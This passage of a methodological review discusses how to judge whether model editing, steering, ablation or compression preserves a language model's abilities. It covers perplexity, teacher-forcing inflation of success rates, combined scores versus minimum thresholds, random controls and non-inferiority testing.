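Gentle LoRA and AlphaEdit had almost the same perplexity, but the LoRA model kept its MMLU score while the AlphaEdit model scored close to guessing. Perplexity tracked accuracy much more reliably within a single method. Across five strengths of random noise, higher perplexity always went with lower accuracy. The same was true of five AlphaEdit runs, except for two that both scored close to guessing. A plausible explanation for LoRA's high perplexity is that training on short factual statements made the model worse at predicting ordinary prose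 but hardly changed how it ranked multiple-choice options.

Given these results, a researcher can use perplexity to compare different strengths of one intervention, but should be much more cautious about using it to compare different methods. A model can also collapse long before its perplexity reaches 1,000, since one edited with AlphaEdit collapsed at about three times its starting perplexity.

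Some researchers now set much tighter limits. *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing* (2026) compares only methods that raise perplexity by no more than 15%. This limit would have excluded every one of Anand's Qwen models that collapsed, and the models that met it all scored within six points of the original on MMLU. It would also have excluded gentle LoRA, whose MMLU score hadn't changed.

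### Supplying the answer during the test

Success rates can be even more misleading than perplexity. Many editing studies use teacher forcing, in which the model receives the question and the correct beginning of the answer and is scored on its prediction for the next token. If the answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", a model that would have started with "Albert" can still get credit for predicting "Conrad" after "Wilhelm". The test also stops at the end of the reference answer, so it doesn't cover anything the model would have written next.

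In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) collected 19,249 questions from three question-answering datasets and used six methods to correct answers that models had got wrong, one edit at a time. Earlier studies had reported success rates of about 96%. When Llama-2-7b-chat wrote its own answers and an LLM judge marked them, the average success rate was 38.5%.

They also changed parts of the test separately, using Llama-3-8b and 3,000 of the questions. The table shows success rates when the prompt contained only the question. GRACE and WISE store edits in added modules.

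| Test | Fine-tuning | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct beginning supplied | 100% | 98.5% | 96.5% | 99.8% | 90.8% |
| Model writes freely, cut to the reference length | 100% | 96.7% | 92.9% | 99.6% | 76.5% |
| Same answers, marked by an LLM judge | 100% | 95.4% | 88.6% | 99.2% | 70.0% |
| Model writes until it stops, marked by an LLM judge | 20.2% | 47.8% | 46.1% | 30.1% | 4.6% |

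Most of the drop here came from letting the model finish its output, although the abstract emphasises teacher forcing, which supplies the correct tokens as the model generates. Teacher forcing made more difference when the prompt also contained task instructions. With those instructions, the score for fine-tuning fell from 93.7% to 80.0% when the model had to generate without being given the correct tokens.

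Edited models often gave the right answer and then repeated it, added irrelevant text or contradicted themselves. One correctly wrote "April 1st" but continued "ends at noon on April 2nd". Although users would still have to read the extra text, a lenient marker might accept some of these answers, so the lowest figures partly reflect a failure to stop rather than a failure to learn the fact.

After 1,000 edits in a row, the success rate in free writing averaged 9.3% across the methods and models, compared with about 42% under the usual test.

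Later studies also found that edited models score higher with teacher forcing than when they write the answer themselves. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, scored AlphaEdit at 96.2% with teacher forcing, 78.0% when the written answer had to match exactly, and 84.4% with an LLM judge. The unedited model scored 45.7% with teacher forcing but wrote the exact answer only 18.1% of the time. Jung, Son and Lim (2026), in *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization*, found a larger gap for AlphaEdit after a long series of edits, 91.2% against 60.4%. *KLOD* (2026) still measures edit success with teacher forcing.

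### Answers the model never writes

Teacher forcing has the same weakness as reading a label from the model's first-token probabilities, because both can count an answer as correct when the model would never write it. Comparing the probabilities of only two answers is even riskier. In *Resolving UnderEdit & OverEdit with Iterative & Neighbor-Assisted Model Editing* (2025), one model had a 100% success rate after four rounds of ROME, measured by whether the new answer was more probable than the old one, but its accuracy was 0% and its perplexity had risen from 55 to about 6,000. After a fifth round, the success rate was zero. Corpus perplexity was the better check here, because the model was broken after both rounds and the comparison only recorded which of the two answers was more probable.

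The choice of test can also reverse a ranking. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (2025) found that MEMIT did best on one dataset under a multiple-choice evaluation and worst under both alternatives.

A format check can catch problems that don't show up under teacher forcing. In *CRANE*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) edited Vision-R1, a model that reasons about images and must put its reasoning and its answer in separate tags. Accuracy under teacher forcing was close to 100%. When the model wrote freely after fine-tuning, none of its outputs had the required format, but an LLM judge classed only 27.5% as repetitive or garbled. A fluency check could therefore have passed most of the outputs, while a format check, like a valid-label rate calculated with a strict parser, would have failed them all.

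### Wrong answers in otherwise sound text

Corpus perplexity detects general collapse well, because a model that can no longer predict ordinary English does badly on almost every sentence. A few wrong facts are much harder to detect. Suppose an edit corrupts ten related facts that each appear once in a corpus of 1,000 sentences, or about 23,000 words. If each corrupted fact adds 10 nats to the total loss, and each word is one token, perplexity rises by only 0.4%. Most corpora won't contain any of the ten facts.

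In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) found a fluent error of this kind. They changed the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English, then prompted the edited models with "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". The models still answered "English", which contradicts the edit. All nine editing methods they tested failed on such negated prompts, on all four datasets. The edits seem to have tied the name to the new word largely regardless of the rest of the sentence. Measuring perplexity on a fixed corpus would rarely test for this error.

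The size of a rise in perplexity can be a poor guide to the harm an edit does. Anand also asked the edited Qwen models questions about unedited facts, each with a correct, an outdated and a deliberately misleading document. Accuracy fell by similar amounts, from 59.2% to 45.4% after MEMIT and to 47.1% after gentle LoRA, although MEMIT had raised perplexity by 17% and gentle LoRA had nearly tripled it.

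## Turning the checks into a decision

After measuring an intervention's effect and side effects, a researcher has to decide whether to accept it, and usually which strength to use. Some studies combine the measurements into one score, while others set a separate threshold for each. These rules can lead to different choices from the same measurements.

### Effect divided by perplexity

To rank ways of steering a model towards concepts such as humour or truthfulness, von Rütte, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2024), in *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space*, proposed the perplexity-normalised effect:

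(effect after − effect before) ÷ (perplexity after ÷ perplexity before)

A classifier measures the effect by estimating the probability that an answer shows the concept. If steering raises this probability by 0.5 and perplexity by 25%, the score is 0.5 ÷ 1.25, or 0.40.

Suppose another intervention makes the model repeat the same joke until it runs out of tokens. The classifier labels almost every output as humorous, so the effect rises by 0.9. If the repetition lowers perplexity by 20%, the score is 0.9 ÷ 0.8, or 1.13, which is much higher than the previous one's even though the output is useless.

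A model that repeats itself can get a low perplexity if a researcher measures perplexity on the model's own output, because repeated text is predictable. Von Rütte and colleagues instead measured perplexity on a corpus of 128 high-quality conversations, so a model's repetition could not lower its score.

The formula also sets a fixed trade-off between effect and perplexity, whichever perplexity is used. Doubling perplexity halves the score, so a gain of 0.9 with doubled perplexity scores 0.45 and beats the 0.40 above. There is no obvious reason for that trade-off, and the experiments on weight edits showed that similar rises in perplexity can accompany very different losses of ability. When steering has the opposite of its intended effect, higher perplexity even improves the score, so a change of −0.2 scores −0.2 if perplexity stays the same but −0.1 if it doubles.

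Von Rütte and colleagues used a separate perplexity limit as well as the ratio. When they listed the best settings for each concept, they reported the strongest push that kept perplexity below 10.

The ratio makes most sense for choosing the strength of one intervention in one model, where perplexity is a more reliable guide. In *Steerable Chatbots*, Bo, Passarella-Ward and colleagues (2026) used it this way to build a slider that moves a chatbot's suggestions between, for example, budget and luxury. They tested strengths from −30 to 30 on five small models and found that the ratio was much lower outside each model's usable range. They limited two models to strengths between −10 and 10. The other three kept the full range, so their real limits may lie beyond it.

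### The AxBench score

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, dropped perplexity and had an LLM judge rate each answer from 0 to 2 on three qualities: whether it contains the intended concept, whether it relates to the request, and whether it is fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean,

3 ÷ (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency)

which is zero if any of the three is zero. Take the fluent paragraph about gymnastics that a steered model gives to someone with a coffee stain. It scores 2 for the concept, 0 for relevance and 2 for fluency. The ordinary average would be a respectable 1.33, but the harmonic mean is 0. The repeated joke also scores 0 if the judge recognises the loop and gives it no marks for fluency. For finding a useful steering method, this is a clear improvement on the ratio.

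The combined score is a poor way to show that an intervention left the model intact. An unsteered model that answers perfectly without mentioning gymnastics scores 0, and so does a broken model that writes gibberish. A score above 0 has the same problem, since an answer that expresses the concept weakly but is perfectly written scores 1.5, the same as one that expresses it strongly but is awkwardly written.

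A high combined score can hide losses in fluency and relevance. Xenos and colleagues' own steering method had the highest combined score of the five conditions, which included the unsteered model. Yet the people who rated the answers for them found the steered answers less fluent than the unsteered model's on 33% of the requests and less relevant on 41%.

The fluency mark is also the least certain of the three. On individual answers, the correlation between people's marks and the judge's was 0.55 for both the concept and relevance, but 0.19 for fluency. People gave 77% of the answers full marks for fluency, while the judge gave most answers a 1. A fluency mark of 1 instead of 2 lowers the combined score of an otherwise perfect answer from 2 to 1.5. The combined score covers only these three qualities, so it misses most of the side effects that SteerScope measures.

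The order of the arithmetic matters too. Two answers with marks of 2, 0, 2 and 0, 2, 2 each have a harmonic mean of zero, as they should. If a researcher first averages the marks across the two answers, they become 1, 1 and 2, and the harmonic mean is 1.2.

### Minimum marks

When steering models towards emotions and personality traits, Xenos and colleagues considered only strengths at which average fluency and average adherence to the prompt each exceeded 85 out of 100, and reported the strongest effect among those. Under this rule, a stronger effect can't compensate for broken text, and a reader can see which requirement a rejected strength failed.

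The choice of minimum is open to objection. Xenos and colleagues write that "Nothing makes 85 special", and they repeated the selection with other minimums. On personality traits, with a minimum of 85, their method increased the effect by an average of 29% over the unsteered model, compared with 24% for Linear-AcT, a rival method. With a minimum of 90, the increase was 17% for their method and 25% for Linear-AcT.

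Part of that reversal may come from missing results. With the minimum at 90, Linear-AcT had no acceptable strength for one of the five traits in the Gemma model, so its average covered only four. The same problem was more obvious with minimums on the AxBench concepts. Raising the minimum from 1.4 to 1.5 out of 2 seemed to improve one method's average gain from 96% to 119%, because 13 of the 45 remaining concepts had dropped out of the comparison. At 1.7, no concepts were left. Leaving out these concepts is the same kind of error as dropping invalid answers. A fairer rule would count a concept with no acceptable strength as a gain of zero, since the researcher can always leave the model unchanged.

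Requiring a minimum average can also let bad outputs through. If a tenth of the answers are gibberish and score 0 for fluency while the rest score 95, the average is 85.5, which passes. A limit on the share of very poor answers would catch this.

Even so, separate minimums are the best of the three rules for claiming that an intervention preserved the model's abilities. Their arbitrary cutoffs are a weakness, but readers can see them and apply others if they disagree. The ratio and the harmonic mean contain trade-offs that are equally arbitrary but harder to see.

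### Minimums for label prompts

The rules can disagree when a model assigns labels, as in this invented example. The intervention is meant to reduce bias in the race labels the model gives to occupations, and the control task uses names with recorded races. "Valid labels" is the share of answers that are readable, and accuracy on names is calculated from readable answers only.

| Intervention | Bias removed | Perplexity | Coverage | Valid labels | Names right |
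|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 99% | 98% | 95% |
| A: mild ablation | 30% | +10% | 98% | 97% | 94% |
| B: labels become random | 95% | +2% | 99% | 100% | 25% |
| C: many lines go missing | 70% | −5% | 60% | 100% | 93% |
| D: stray punctuation appears | 34% | +58% | 99% | 98% | 94% |

The harmonic mean below combines the bias removed, the share of requested answers with a valid label, and accuracy on names. The minimums are 95% for coverage, 95% for valid labels, and 92% for accuracy on names.

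| Intervention | Effect ÷ perplexity ratio | Harmonic mean | Minimum marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.27 | 0.55 | Pass |
| B | 0.93 | 0.49 | Fail on names |
| C | 0.74 | 0.72 | Fail on coverage |
| D | 0.22 | 0.60 | Pass |

A researcher using the ratio would choose the model that labels people at random, while one using the harmonic mean would choose the model that leaves out two-fifths of the list. The minimums leave a choice between A and D, which have similar effects. D's 58% rise in perplexity is a good reason to read its outputs and decide whether the punctuation matters. A change in perplexity in either direction works better as a reason to read the outputs than as a fourth minimum.

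*Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression* (Wang and Bagci, 2026) provides evidence that format and knowledge need separate minimums. Wang and Bagci damaged eight models in seven ways, including adding noise, switching off neurons and pruning weights. They gave the models 16 short-answer tasks in four formats, one of which required writing the answer twice inside a template. At intermediate levels of damage, 83% of the errors in this format broke the template, and 79% of the outputs that broke it still contained the right answer. When the models wrote only the answer, 0.2% of errors were format failures.

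A fall in coverage or validity can be an early sign of damage, appearing while the model still has the information needed to answer correctly. Scoring every unreadable answer as wrong on the control task would mix failures to give a readable answer with loss of that information.

The same study helps with choosing a control task. For each task, Wang and Bagci measured how much more probable the undamaged model made the right answer than the most probable wrong one. Tasks with a small gap failed earlier in every model. In the two fact-recall tasks where they compared rare and common answers, the rare ones failed first. A control that uses only very familiar names might therefore pass after the model has lost less familiar ones, so it should include some that the original model only just gets right. This pattern didn't hold for long answers, and the study didn't test steering or autoencoder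 features, though switching off neurons is a fairly similar intervention.

A minimum for accuracy should also allow for guessing. Wang and Bagci do this by dividing the accuracy above chance after the damage by the accuracy above chance before it. With four races to choose from, guessing scores 25%, so a fall from 95% to 60% leaves half the original accuracy above chance. With two genders, guessing scores 50%, and the same fall leaves only 22%.

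### Which comparisons to make

The unchanged model should answer the same prompts under the same token limit, and the same program should read its answers. Without that baseline, a result such as Shan and Mueller's 73.6% valid labels for race and occupation can't show whether the intervention did any harm.

A random control tests whether the chosen direction or features matter. For steering, the researcher draws each coordinate of a vector from a normal distribution and scales the vector to the same length as the steering vector. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) did this for a direction that affects whether models decline to answer. The cosine between the two vectors was within about 0.02 of zero, as expected, because a random vector in thousands of dimensions is almost certain to be nearly perpendicular to any given vector. Steering more strongly along the random direction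 had no clear systematic effect on abstention, but the experiment used only one generation run, so small effects could have gone unnoticed.

One random vector is rather few for a comparison. If a researcher uses 19, the real direction would have a larger effect than all of them by chance only one time in 20. For feature ablation, the equivalent is to remove several random sets of equally active features. If removing those sets does just as much damage, the damage may come from removing that many features, whichever they are.

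Random vectors of equal length are a weaker control than they seem, because they tend to affect the output less than the vector being tested. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, found that the outputs of four models were sensitive to movement in only a few dozen directions, about 1% of the dimensions of their activations. Random vectors mostly miss those directions. Vectors built from the difference between two average activations had 90% more influence on the output than random ones of the same length. For a small push, the KL divergence between the outputs before and after grows with the square of that influence, so it would be about 3.6 times as large for such a vector as for a random one.

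That helps explain why Luikham's random directions barely raised perplexity. It also means a real direction can easily outperform a random one of equal length just because it disturbs the model more. A stricter test would add a second control, a random vector lengthened until it changes the output distribution as much as the real one does.

Researchers also need to test several strengths, in units scaled to the model's activations. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) found that steering in the usual raw units moved activations by 12% to 27% of their length, depending on the Qwen3 model. Larger models appeared easier to steer under this procedure. When they expressed strength as a fraction of activation length and chose the layer and strength on separate concepts, they found no significant trend with size, although their data still allowed a moderate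 one. The effect rose with strength, peaked and then declined.

When a study tries 14 strengths, the best result will be partly luck. AxBench used half of each concept's ten requests to choose a strength and the other half to calculate the score. A study with minimum marks should also split its requests this way, because the strongest setting that just passes is especially likely to have passed by luck.

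### Why "no significant difference" isn't enough

Suppose an intervention lowers the valid-label rate by 1.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −4.5 to +1.5. The interval includes zero, so the fall isn't statistically significant. But the interval also includes a fall of 4.5 points, so the result doesn't show that the intervention preserved validity.

A non-inferiority test puts the burden of proof on the claim of preservation. Before seeing the results, the researcher declares the largest acceptable fall, called the margin. The claim passes only if the whole interval lies above that limit. With a margin of two points, the lower end of the interval would have to be above −2, but it is −4.5, so the claim fails.

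The evidence is weak. The 95% interval extends 3 points either side of the estimate, so the standard error is 3 ÷ 1.96, or 1.53 points. The estimate is 0.5 points better than the limit, which is only about a third of a standard error. If the true fall were exactly at the two-point limit, a result at least this favourable would occur about 37% of the time.

Failing the test doesn't show that the intervention did harm, and the researcher needs more data to find out. With many more prompts, the estimate might still be −1.5 but the interval might run from −1.9 to −1.1. The fall would then be statistically significant, but the intervention would pass because the fall is smaller than the margin. The usual test instead gives researchers a reason to use fewer prompts, because that makes them more likely to find "no significant difference".

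*SemanticFold* (2026), a study of compressing the sequences that models process, rightly states in advance that an interval containing zero "is not treated as evidence of equivalence". This precaution was wise, because one model's reasoning accuracy fell even though it got better at predicting fixed text.

*Closing the Social-Semantic Gap* (2026) used a non-inferiority test to check whether shortening users' prompts made answers worse. It compared 121 pairs of answers on a 15-point quality scale. An ordinary test found no significant difference (p = 0.21), and the non-inferiority test passed with a margin of 1 point, chosen in advance (p = 0.01). The published test statistics imply that quality fell by about 0.35 points, with a standard error of 0.28. With a margin of half a point, the same data would have failed the test (p ≈ 0.29). The margin therefore needs to be justified by how large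 a drop users would notice or tolerate.

The number of answers needed depends on how often the two models disagree. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, gives the formula

n = 6.18 × d ÷ m²

where d is the share of items on which one model succeeds and the other fails, and m is the margin. It assumes that there is no true difference and aims for an 80% chance of passing. If 5% of labels change between valid and invalid, a two-point margin requires 773 independent answers. A one-point margin requires four times as many. Answers in the same list tend to succeed or fail together, so the real number would be higher, and Shan and Mueller's 328 answers per occupation task would be too few.

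The sample-size formula is correct for non-inferiority, where only a fall matters. Singh uses it for equivalence, which also requires ruling out a rise. With the number of items it gives, the chance of passing an equivalence test is only about 60%, and raising that to 80% would take roughly 39% more items.

Few claims seem to meet this standard. Singh audited 16 claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original and found none with a margin declared in advance. These claims concern compression, but the same statistical reasoning applies to steering or ablation.

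When a study sets several minimums, the model has to pass the test for every one. This doesn't make a false claim of preservation more likely, so the researcher needn't use a stricter significance level for each test. However, a true claim becomes harder to establish, because if three independent tests each have an 80% chance of passing, all three will pass only 51% of the time.

### What to report

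A reader who wants to judge a claim of preservation needs these figures:

- The intended effect at every strength tested. Side effects mean little without it, and results at one strength can be a poor guide to the next.
- Perplexity before and after, with its median and spread, the name of the scoring model and the text it scored. A large change in either direction is a reason to read the outputs.
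- Coverage and valid-label rate, with the rules for reading answers. By changing only the rule that extracted answers to school mathematics problems, Singh moved one model's accuracy from 23.2% to 56.6%.
- The number of times each label appears. These counts reveal label collapse.
- Accuracy on a control task, along with the score expected from guessing. Valid labels can all be wrong.
- The same figures for the unchanged model and for several random controls. They show how much of the result comes from the chosen intervention.
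- The change in each figure, with its interval and the margin declared in advance. Without a margin, "preserved" has no definite meaning.
- The number of answers that went from right to wrong and from wrong to right. In one of Singh's comparisons, two compressed versions of a model differed by only 0.58 points in accuracy, but one was right and the other wrong on 17.7% of the questions.
- The individual outputs. Other researchers can then recount the labels under different rules or apply a stricter minimum.
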